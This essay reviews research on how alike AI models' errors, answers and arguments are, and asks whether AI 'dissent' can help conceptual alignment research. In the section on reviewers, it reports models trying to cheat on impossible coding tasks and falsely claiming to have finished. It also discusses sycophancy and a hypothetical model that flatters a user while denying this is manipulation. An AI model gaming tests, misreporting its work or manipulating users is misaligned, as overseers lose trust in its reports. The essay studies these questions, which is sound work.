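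Conceptual arguments are harder to check than multiplication, and a shared blind spot can affect the checking too. A model that has learned to treat dominated strategies as obviously irrational may examine every step of the coherence argument except the one that assumes they are. But a critic can find a weakness without knowing the right answer. If someone had asked a model trained on the medical literature of 1970 how Palmer's study could have missed bacteria, it might have pointed out that he had used only one kind of stain.

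## How similar the answers and ideas of current AI systems are

A researcher who suspects that a model is repeating a common mistake can ask a model from another company, but this helps only if the other model doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers can test whether models share mistakes most easily by using questions with known answers, although these questions are the least like conceptual alignment research.

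### Shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, since accurate models often agree just because they are right. The study covered 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard at the company Hugging Face. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

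Random picking is a weak comparison, though. People who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two students who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Without data from human test-takers, we can't tell how much more.

Differences between pairs of models are harder to explain away, because every model on a leaderboard faced the same questions. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. According to the researchers' regression, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 percent of their shared errors. Two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average agree on about 74 percent. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. It is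 still bad news for anyone who hopes to get independent opinions by asking the best model from each company. (These rates can't go straight into the formula for the effective number of opinions, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong.)

Shared errors also make models less useful as checkers. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Models less accurate than the grading model got grades that were too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. An AI system that checks another system's objection to the coherence argument could likewise approve a bad step because it makes the same mistake.

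Different models can also reject the same applicants. The researchers simulated a labor market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Someone who asks twenty models whether a neglected approach deserves a month's work may likewise find that all of them reject it.

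### Open-ended answers

Most questions that people ask AI systems have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such prompts from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 25 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Two texts with the same embedding score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. For 79 percent of model-prompt combinations, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

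For comparison, randomly paired responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that those pairs answered different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt will share a topic, a language and a rough length even if their ideas have nothing in common. They therefore compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Part of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random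 pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to identify what each response to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. A river was mentioned in 80.5 percent of 750 responses from 15 newer models and in 90.2 percent of the responses that the original researchers shared with them. The responses agreed strongly in substance, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human metaphors but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

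One-word answers avoid the need to measure similarity in meaning, because two answers either match or they don't. In the October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models answered that prompt with "oak" 95 percent of the time. For 28 of the prompts, one word made up at least 80 percent of the answers. When Parikh asked the models just to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

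Psychologists had earlier asked American students to list examples of various categories, 20 of which overlap with Parikh's. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students' first responses. For trees, only 31 percent of the students began with oak. The comparison isn't exact, because the students wrote lists and the models gave a single word, but the gap is large. When each model had one vote, the models' answers were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for people.

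### Valid alternatives that go unmentioned

Giving the same answer every time is a fault only if other good answers exist. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures how much of the range of valid answers a model covers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the models in the paper's main example gave only Euclid's across ten attempts. In 100 responses about a famous physicist, models named about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein. The physicist result is less worrying because many people on that list aren't famous. Finding proofs is closer to conceptual research, where a different argument for the same conclusion can reveal which assumptions the conclusion needs.

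Models gave many more names when Kirsten and colleagues changed how they asked. In ten separate sessions with the same prompt, a model gave on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. The researchers also tried asking for ten people at once, asking for someone else after each answer, and listing the names to avoid. Across the whole set of prompts, asking for ten at once added a median of 51 names, and each of the other two methods added more than 80. However, in 22 percent of follow-up rounds the model added no new valid name, usually because it repeated one it had been told to avoid, and 71 percent of the names from one older model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

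A model can therefore give a wider range of answers than its usual answer suggests. A researcher who opens ten sessions and asks for an objection in each may get the same one ten times, but she could get several different ones from a single session that includes a list of earlier objections. She would still have to throw out the bad objections, which is harder than checking whether a name belongs to a real physicist.

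### When models talk to one another

Letting models respond to one another may not get them past the obvious answer. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic for 1,000 rounds, and did this three times with each of five models. The conversations kept adding new words but explored only a narrow range of meanings. The last 500 rounds had an average distance of only 0.19 from the first ten, where 0 means identical. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range.

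Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways to prevent this, including changing the personas, mixing models from different developers, varying group size, and using versions with less safety training. None reliably helped. In one model, Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary about 36 times larger, but the range of meanings within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but mostly because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

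These aimless conversations probably exaggerate the problem, because a research group would give its models a question and supply new papers and criticism. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kong and colleagues saw a similar leveling-off when a single model kept responding to its own output, so the problem may not require interaction between models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies groups of models generating ideas, attributes the loss of diversity to how the models interact. That explanation is closer to Zollman's account of human researchers.

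Adding a dissenter to a group of models may change the group's outputs more than its views. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) introduced temporary dissent into groups of models and measured changes in outputs and underlying views separately. Groups running GPT-4o mini behaved roughly as the theory of transient diversity predicts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outputs became more varied without a corresponding change in views, so a researcher who saw only the transcript might think the group had reconsidered the question.

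### Arguments on contested questions

Of these measurements, the one based on public debates is closest to conceptual research. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates, in which several invited writers answer the same question. They had five models from different developers write essays on the same questions, then identified each essay's main argument. They counted an argument as unique if no other essay from the same group in that debate made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3 percent were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In longer essays from the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 percent for humans and 18.4 percent for models.

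In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about religious purification, differences between cultures, or the need to accept that life is messy.

The human baseline probably overstates how much people's ideas differ, since editors invite people to a debate partly because they expect them to disagree. Five people chosen at random would repeat one another more, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 65 to 3.

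The models differed much less from the humans in which side they took. On questions with two sides, the models supported the proposition 56 percent of the time and opposed it 35 percent, compared with 50 and 43 percent for the human writers. Comparing only their conclusions would therefore have missed most of the difference. The models' supporting points also overlapped more, since among essays with the same main argument, 9.1 percent of them were unique, compared with 41 percent of the human writers'. If models also behave this way on alignment questions, they could split fairly evenly over whether capable agents maximize expected utility and still give only two or three reasons in total.

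Conclusions still matter if we want to know whether models share a philosophical position and whether experts reject it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in an open box, and has put a million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take the closed box alone. The contents no longer change, so taking both boxes always gives a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Yet players who take only the closed box usually get a million, while those who take both usually get a thousand.

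If every model doubted that the external world exists, that would be correlated dissent, since a large majority of the philosophers in the 2020 survey believe it does. The philosophers were split on Newcomb's problem, so models that all took both boxes by default would be more uniform than the experts but wouldn't be dissenting from a consensus. The essays don't help us predict either result, because the debates concern public affairs and culture and the writers aren't a sample of experts.

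### Where the sameness comes from

Word frequency alone doesn't support the simplest explanation for why models give similar answers, which is that they repeat whatever is most common in their training text. Parikh found that the models' favorite answer was also the most commonly used word among their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models asked for a vegetable said "carrot" 92 percent of the time and "potato" less than one percent. Training text could still matter through associations, for example if writers who want an example of a vegetable often choose a carrot.

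Some developers publish copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so researchers can see when its answers become similar to those of other models. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B this way. Before post-training, 23 percent of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. After the first stage of post-training, in which the developers trained it on sample answers, 54 percent did. Part of this increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Later stages of training on preferences and rewards barely changed the percentage. Two smaller models also changed most at the first stage.

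But the models favored those answers even before post-training. When Parikh compared the probabilities they gave to about six leading answers in each category, the eventual favorite came first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, versus 17 percent by chance. So the preference seems to come largely from the original training text, and post-training makes the models give those answers more often. "Serendipity" is an exception. The largest OLMo model never chose it in 199 attempts before post-training. After the first stage of post-training, it was the model's most common answer, at 14 percent, but later stages reduced its share to 2 percent.

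Post-training can also increase variety. Two DeepSeek models on Parikh's list come from the same original training run, yet their favorite answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Developers therefore have some control over how conventional their models are, if they choose to measure it. Letting a model reason before answering tends to make it more conventional. Of 25 models that allow users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave less common answers without it. That may not apply to hard arguments, where reasoning could reveal an objection that a quick answer would miss.

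Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Parikh's prompts and the basic debate prompts mention no user opinion, so they measure what models say without this influence. Sycophancy could make answers more or less alike. If a model defended the coherence argument to its supporters and attacked it to its critics, its answers would vary across a divided field because the users' opinions vary. In a field that mostly accepts the argument, the same tendency would reduce dissent.

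Conversations between models provide some indirect evidence. When Kong and colleagues altered a model's internal workings to make it less sycophantic, its conversations did not become reliably more diverse. But *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites work by Wynn and others in which debates between models often suffered from sycophancy and "disagreement collapse." Agents in such debates may give up a sound objection because another agent pushed back. We can't tell from either result how often a model's dissent follows a human researcher's opinion.

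### Varied words and varied ideas

Sampling is the easiest way to get different outputs, but it often changes only the wording. Kirsten and colleagues found that more randomness did not substantially increase the number of valid answers a model covered. This agrees with the temperature results from the conversations between models.

Changing the prompt can increase variety more. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and tried four other phrasings meant to encourage originality. The poet prompt raised the effective number of independent directions in which the responses' embeddings varied from 13.8 to 44.8. The variety of ideas grew much less, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to about 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48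 percent to about 35 percent under the best phrasings.

Embeddings are of some use for measuring differences between ideas. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Differences in vocabulary correlated with these judgments at about 0.65, and differences between embeddings at about 0.8. Language models did best, at over 0.9, when the researchers told them what counts as a real difference for the task, such as a different plot in a story. The study covered 105 pairs and left out mathematical problem-solving because the annotators didn't know enough mathematics. Annotators who don't know conceptual alignment research would have the same difficulty with its arguments. For example, they may see both the objection that preferences can have gaps and the objection that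 the cited theorems don't concern dominated strategies as technical complaints about decision theory.

Researchers who want many ideas at once can plan for variety before they generate anything. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) compared several methods by having three models produce 150 outputs for each of twelve creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or finding a new use for a shoe.

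- Telling the model to make its response stand out from others that it might generate for the same task raised the average distance between outputs by 0.04 to 0.06. It used about 10 percent more tokens (fragments of text), and automatic quality scores went up.
- Asking the model once for five broad directions, and then generating 30 outputs in each, increased diversity more.
- Combining the two gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost.

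A research group could copy this by asking a model to list the ways the coherence argument might fail and then assigning sessions to each. Strevens's Superintendent assigns scientists to research directions in the same way. But the list comes from the model, so any approach missing from the list gets no sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured diversity mainly with embeddings, so some of the gain may be in wording rather than ideas.

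Using models from different developers seems to add variety, though less than one might hope. Kim, Chang and colleagues asked each of their five models for a deliberately varied set of essays. A single model recovered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct arguments the human writers had made, and all five together recovered 74 percent. Some of that gain comes from having five times as many essays. Together, the models found 98 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68 percent of those that just one person had made. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts based on brainstorming and other design methods. The prompts made individual ideas more original, but the models' ideas remained similar to one another.

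Depending on the model, between 40 and 52 percent of the main arguments in the varied essays had no counterpart among the human essays for the same debate. These could be good arguments that no invited writer happened to make, or ones that the writers had rightly ignored. Kim, Chang and colleagues measured overlap, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Similarity among answers that depart from the consensus

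Nearly all these studies measure similarity over all answers, but the case for AI dissent depends on similarity among the answers that depart from the consensus. High overall similarity doesn't show how similar those dissenting answers are. For example, if a model defends the coherence argument in 80 percent of sessions and attacks it in the rest, the attacks might all use one objection or divide equally among ten.

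| Objections used in the attacks | Chance that two sessions give the same answer | Chance that two attacks use the same objection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 68% | 100% |
| Ten, equally common | 64% | 10% |

The overall figures are almost identical because they mostly reflect the sessions that defend the argument. A researcher looking for new objections would care only about the last column.

In his census, Parikh looked at categories in which one answer dominates and recorded what models say when they don't give it. Of the condiments other than "ketchup", 91 percent were "mustard". Of the vegetables other than "carrot", 83 percent were "broccoli", and of the fruits other than "apple", 77 percent were "mango". Two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, said "mango" eight times out of eight, so either would look like an independent dissenter if examined alone.

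Some of these percentages are based on few answers. When the most common answer makes up 95 percent of about 840 answers, only about 40 remain, and five models that consistently give another answer could account for all of them. Parikh also doesn't report how often people who don't give the most common answer agree on the next one. Like the models, most people who don't say "ketchup" might say "mustard."

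Models still gave similar answers when asked for something unusual. An earlier panel of 44 models named four different fruits when Parikh asked for a fruit and twelve when he asked for an unusual one, but 44 percent of the unusual answers were "durian" and 34 percent were "rambutan". If models were asked to challenge the consensus on an alignment question, most might likewise give the best-known objection.

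Results about condiments may not apply to arguments, however. A model that attacks the coherence argument has to give a reason, and there may be many more possible reasons than familiar condiments. An experiment could directly measure how varied models' reasons are.

It would start with about twenty claims that most specialists accept. Some could come from the survey of philosophers. For alignment, someone would first have to survey researchers, because what we know of their consensus is mostly based on impressions. Newcomb's problem and its variants would make a good comparison, because experts are divided on them and so there is no consensus to reject. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have compiled a dataset of such problems.

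The experimenters would put each claim to ten models from different developers, in 100 new sessions per model, and ask for a verdict and the main reason for it. They would keep only the sessions that rejected the claim. Specialists who didn't know which model had written an answer would then sort the reasons by the premise they attack. If $p_r$ is the share of model A's dissenting answers that use objection $r$, and $q_r$ is the same share for model B, the chance that a dissenting answer from each uses the same objection is

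$$s=\sum_r p_r\,q_r.$$

Suppose model A always attacks Completeness, while model B attacks it half the time and otherwise argues that an agent can plan its trades. Then $s$ is 0.5. Comparing sessions of the same model would show how much of the similarity comes from shared weights.

The result would mean little without answers from human dissenters for comparison. The experimenters should ask researchers who reject each claim for their main reason, preferably in person, because the metaphor pilot seems to have attracted many AI-written answers. If two human critics give the same objection 20 percent of the time and two models do so 60 percent of the time, models from other companies are poor substitutes for other human critics. If the figures are similar, AI dissent is about as varied as human dissent and far cheaper to produce. The specialists could also mark any sound objection they hadn't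 seen before, since a single new objection would be more useful than a varied set of familiar ones.

Further sessions could test for sycophancy by varying the opinion the user mentions. The experimenters should check whether the objections change with the verdicts, because a sycophantic model might still find different reasons for each user. Other sessions would ask openly for the strongest objection, or for a list of possible weaknesses to develop in separate sessions.

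The main part would take 20,000 sessions, which a laboratory can run easily. If 5 percent of them reject the claim, the specialists will have about 1,000 arguments to sort. At three minutes per argument, that takes each specialist 50 hours. At least two specialists should sort each argument, because people disagree about which arguments are the same. When two annotators compared pairs of main arguments from the newspaper debates on a four-point scale, their agreement was only moderate. It was good when they only had to decide whether the arguments substantially overlapped.

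## Judging dissent where no experiment can settle the question

Barry Marshall's colleagues didn't believe his claim that bacteria cause ulcers until other groups repeated his work. A minority that is right helps a research community only if the community eventually recognizes that it is right. Gastroenterologists could use patients and microscopes to check Marshall's claim. In conceptual alignment research, somebody has to read the minority's argument and judge it correctly, and AI systems can produce such arguments much faster than anyone can read them.

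Suppose a research group collects 100 AI objections to views that most of the field accepts, and 2 of them are sound. Reviewers accept 60 percent of sound objections and 10 percent of unsound ones. On average they accept 1.2 sound objections and 9.8 unsound ones, so about 11 percent of the objections they accept are sound. If each review takes five hours, reviewing all 100 takes 500 hours, or about 417 hours for each sound objection accepted. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

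Let $b$ be the share of objections that are sound, $t$ and $f$ the rates at which reviewers accept sound and unsound ones, and $h$ the hours per review. Then

$$\frac{\text{sound objections accepted}}{\text{unsound objections accepted}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{t}{f},\qquad \text{hours per sound objection accepted}=\frac{h}{b\,t}.$$

| Change to the example | Share of accepted objections that are sound | Hours per sound objection accepted |
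|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 417 |
| Reviewers accept every sound objection | 17% | 250 |
| Reviewers accept 5% of unsound objections | 20% | 417 |
| Reviewers accept 1% of unsound objections | 55% | 417 |
| 4 of the 100 objections are sound | 20% | 208 |

The work of reviewing depends mainly on how many of the objections are sound, but whether the group can trust what it accepts depends mostly on how often reviewers accept unsound objections. In the example, even reviewers who recognized every sound objection would accept about five unsound ones for each sound one. For half of the accepted objections to be sound, reviewers would have to be 49 times as likely to accept a sound objection as an unsound one, and in the example they are only six times as likely.

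Mistaken acceptances also take up time once people act on them. If each accepted objection leads to 160 hours of further work, the total time spent per sound objection is about 1,900 hours. Halving the rate of mistaken acceptances reduces this to about 1,200 hours. So this rate probably matters most, but it is very hard to measure because reviewers of a conceptual argument may never find out that they were wrong.

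### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Reviewers may accept unsound arguments more often when an AI wrote them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give several reasons to expect this, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about plans in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. That research would end in an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't pursuing a hidden aim, and they fear the estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong.

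Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks do not. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgment on others is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible ether. Experiments eventually helped to correct them, but a developer who trusts an overly optimistic safety estimate may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

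Judging an objection to the coherence argument is probably a task of the second kind. If so, reviewers' mistakes won't be spread evenly across objections. Researchers who learned early on that only irrational agents pursue dominated strategies might reject every good objection to that idea, and readily accept bad objections to ideas they already doubt. Reviewers could then accept 60 percent of sound objections overall but almost none of the ones the field most needs to hear. Bowkis and colleagues add that deciding whether a body of research is broad enough is also hard to supervise, so the same flawed judgment may determine which neglected approaches anyone tries.

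Training can make this worse. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. A user can produce a similar effect without training. Suppose she has a system write ten versions of each objection, and reviewers accept the objection if any version convinces them. If each version of an unsound objection has an independent 10 percent chance of convincing them, reviewers will accept 65 percent of the unsound objections, along with nearly all the sound ones. Only 3 percent of the accepted objections are then sound, which is hardly better than picking objections at random.

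AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The equivalent in a philosophical argument is harder to identify, but perhaps a system would describe five theorems accurately and then badly misstate a sixth. A reviewer might stop after checking the first five, because a human author who had been that careful would seldom make such a mistake.

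Reviewers also have to combine the objections they accept. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is safe, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Treating the papers as independent would make the AI seem much safer than it is. With dissent, the same error would make the consensus seem weaker than it is. Suppose that each of five objections to the coherence argument has an even chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 97 percent. If all five assume that training never closes a gap in an agent's preferences, and are sound exactly when that is true, the chance is only 50 percent. Reviewers could miss the shared assumption if it is left unstated.

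The evidence so far comes mainly from outside conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The claim that reviewers will miss similar errors in conceptual arguments is plausible but remains a prediction.

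### When the humans are wrong

These arguments also give some support to AI dissent. Bowkis and colleagues include biases shared by human reviewers in their list of sources of correlated error. Another human reviewer won't catch a mistake that all of them make, but a system that makes different mistakes might. This isn't guaranteed, because models learn from human writing and can pick up the same biases. But their training data also includes a great deal from outside the field, and they have no reputation to protect in its disputes.

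Some objections to shared errors are also easy to confirm, such as Thornley's claim about what the coherence theorems state. Reviewers might accept 95 percent of the sound objections of this kind and 1 percent of the unsound ones. Even if only 2 in 100 objections were sound, about two thirds of the accepted ones would be sound. An AI system that found only misquoted theorems and missing premises would be well worth having, since such errors can apparently last for a decade in a field where everyone assumes that someone else has checked.

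It also seems sensible for reviewers to accept weaker objections to a claim that a system is safe than to a claim that it is dangerous. If they wrongly accept an objection to the safety claim, the developer loses time, but if they wrongly accept an objection to the warning, the developer may release a system it shouldn't.

But there has to be a limit on delaying releases because of objections. If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, delay is the better choice whenever an objection has more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. The objections that reviewers accepted in the first example easily pass that test, at 11 percent, but so do the 100 objections that nobody has reviewed yet, at 2 percent. A developer that delayed for every such objection would never release anything, because an AI system can always write another one.

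### Judging the argument or judging its source

People can evaluate an argument by examining it or by considering where it came from. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both.

AI systems could help with output-focused evaluation by breaking it into smaller tasks and helping with each, or by debating each other in front of a human judge. Developers could also train a system to imitate the verdicts of a slow and expensive evaluation process. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can make up for every lack of expertise, since a large team of untrained crowd workers probably couldn't assess new research in string theory even with AI help. However, he is mainly interested in research by AI systems at the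 level of the best human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level.

Process-focused evaluation means studying how a system behaves on questions where people can check its answers, then judging whether it will behave the same way where they can't. For example, a developer might record how often a system's objections to mathematical claims are correct. That record would raise confidence in its philosophical objections only if the ability carries over to philosophy. Nobody can observe this directly, but examining the model's internal workings might help.

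Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob. If this worked, people could trust the imitation about as much as they trust Bob. The imitation would make a good reviewer but a poor dissenter, because it would mostly raise the objections Bob would have raised anyway.

His main proposal is to automate empirical alignment research first. Huge numbers of automated researchers could then test evaluation methods before anyone relied on them for conceptual work. He is fairly optimistic about this, because scientists have a good record of evaluating each other's experiments.

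Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic. They point out that even a routine search for bad behavior requires many small judgments, such as which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what the model did. They also argue that existing methods for breaking up an evaluation don't handle the last step well, which is recombining uncertain answers that depend on each other.

Carlsmith's optimism seems reasonable for a single objection. Debate was designed for claims that debaters can divide into the steps of a deductive argument, and an objection to one premise of the coherence argument is such a claim. Deciding whether fifty of these objections should change the consensus is much more like the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

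Both approaches also need examples of good work to compare the results with. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose standard a "top human expert" should meet. A reviewer's acceptance rates for sound and unsound objections are only as meaningful as the judgments used to label the objections.

### Dissent from unfamiliar premises

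The most valuable AI objections might start from premises that no human researcher would have considered, and they might also be the hardest to check. Carlsmith's view of philosophy helps show when each is likely.

Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Advanced AI systems will often have to do this, for example if they discover ways of influencing people that nobody has classified as manipulation or as honest persuasion. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept, only ways that people would endorse after careful thought, so he wants AI systems to do philosophy in a human-like way. He expects advanced systems to be capable of this and thinks getting them to do it is the harder problem. He doesn't think they have to match human thinking exactly, since it doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't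 kill people or lie about its motives.

This suggests treating dissent about what will happen differently from dissent about how to apply a concept. Whether training will preserve gaps in an agent's preferences has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's way of doing philosophy, and a system that starts from strange premises could find it before human researchers do. But suppose a system flatters a user and denies that this is manipulation, because he enjoys the flattery and would choose it again. Reviewers may find no mistake in its reasoning and still have no reason to agree, since it may just be using a different concept of manipulation.

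Even when there is an answer, reviewing objections with unfamiliar premises takes more time. If each review takes fifteen hours instead of five, and reviewers recognize only 20 percent of the sound objections, they spend 3,750 hours for each sound objection they accept. That is nine times the original figure, so each accepted objection would have to be worth about nine times as much. Some might be, because an objection on familiar premises is often already in the literature, while one that nobody else could have thought of might redirect a field.

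An AI system can make its dissent easier to judge by arguing conditionally. It can claim that the coherence argument fails if a certain premise is true, and reviewers can check that claim without accepting the premise. It can also look for another argument for the same conclusion that uses only premises they already accept. If there isn't one, the reviewers at least know which premise to examine. If the system can't connect an objection to anything its readers believe, the objection may still be correct, but they can't tell by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues think that making superintelligent AI safe might require arguments that humans can't follow, in which case only process-focused evaluation would be left.

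### Reviewers with different standards

The first example assumed that all reviewers mean the same thing by "sound." If some care most about formal rigor and others about how real systems are trained, they may reach different verdicts on the same objection without either side being mistaken. Michelini and Osorio, in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated such communities using an NK landscape, but letting agents disagree about the value of some combinations of decisions. They measured a community's success by how highly its members, each using her own standards, rated the approaches they ended up with.

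In the main setting, with thirty agents and ten decisions, communities with mixed standards outperformed uniform ones once the agents disagreed about roughly 30 percent of the values. This happened only if every agent was in contact with every other and shared both her favorite approach and the ones she had just tried and rejected. An approach that one agent had rejected could then reach a colleague who found it better than any she already had. When agents communicated less, many such approaches were lost, and mixed standards made the community less successful. Uniform communities also did better in the first 30 to 40 rounds.

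The advantage disappeared when Michelini and Osorio assumed that only one standard was correct. They chose one agent's standard at random and scored everyone by it. Communities with mixed standards then never outperformed uniform ones, and they did worse the more their standards diverged.

In the test behind this second result, every member of a uniform community automatically judges by the correct standard. The simulation therefore doesn't cover a field that is uniform and wrong, which is when a field most needs dissent. So the result may not apply to a question like whether a particular AI system will turn on its users, even though that question presumably has a correct answer.

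The result about sharing applies to AI more directly. A system that drafts ten objections and presents only the one it rates highest discards nine that another researcher might have valued. Keeping those nine in a searchable record would take very little effort, but asking everyone to read them would take up a lot of researchers' time. Michelini and Osorio leave the effort of communicating out of their model.

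### When dissent gets in the way

Some philosophers argue that certain kinds of dissent do more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, discuss a graph published by the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that showed a sharp recent rise in temperature. Two critics claimed that the rise came from bad data and a statistical choice. Climate scientists quickly found serious errors in the criticism, but a congressman used it to demand Mann's computer code, funding sources and research history. Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent can slow research by forcing scientists to keep answering objections they have already answered and by making some of them afraid to state strong conclusions.

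They propose four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful to the growth of knowledge:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Research on the chemical bisphenol A illustrates the condition about standards. The chemical is dangerous because it resembles estrogen, but some industry-funded studies tested it for harm using a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen.

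Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think no one has found a satisfactory way to identify harmful dissent. According to Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, are working against the interests of drug companies. The condition about producers therefore misses two of the clearest cases. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, since one group may regard as signal what the other discards as noise. Their *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) goes further and calls it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy.

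Miller tries to keep the idea and replace the conditions. He would count dissent as inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses standards of evidence that make some result nearly impossible to reach. His example of the last fault is a researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybugs and found that almost all of them died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, emphasizes that answering objections takes resources that scientists could have used for discovery.

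All these authors had human dissenters in mind. Their criteria can be tested on a hypothetical AI case in which a laboratory publishes an argument that a common training method could produce a dangerous system, and a company that uses the method has an AI write a thousand objections. Wrongly rejecting the argument could be disastrous, the objections protect the company at the public's expense, and the risks to the company and to the public fall largely on different people. But each objection may be competent, and conceptual alignment research has few established standards that it could violate, so Biddle and Leuschner's conditions might not all be met. Miller's fairness condition would probably cover this case, although people would disagree about which distributions of risk are fair.

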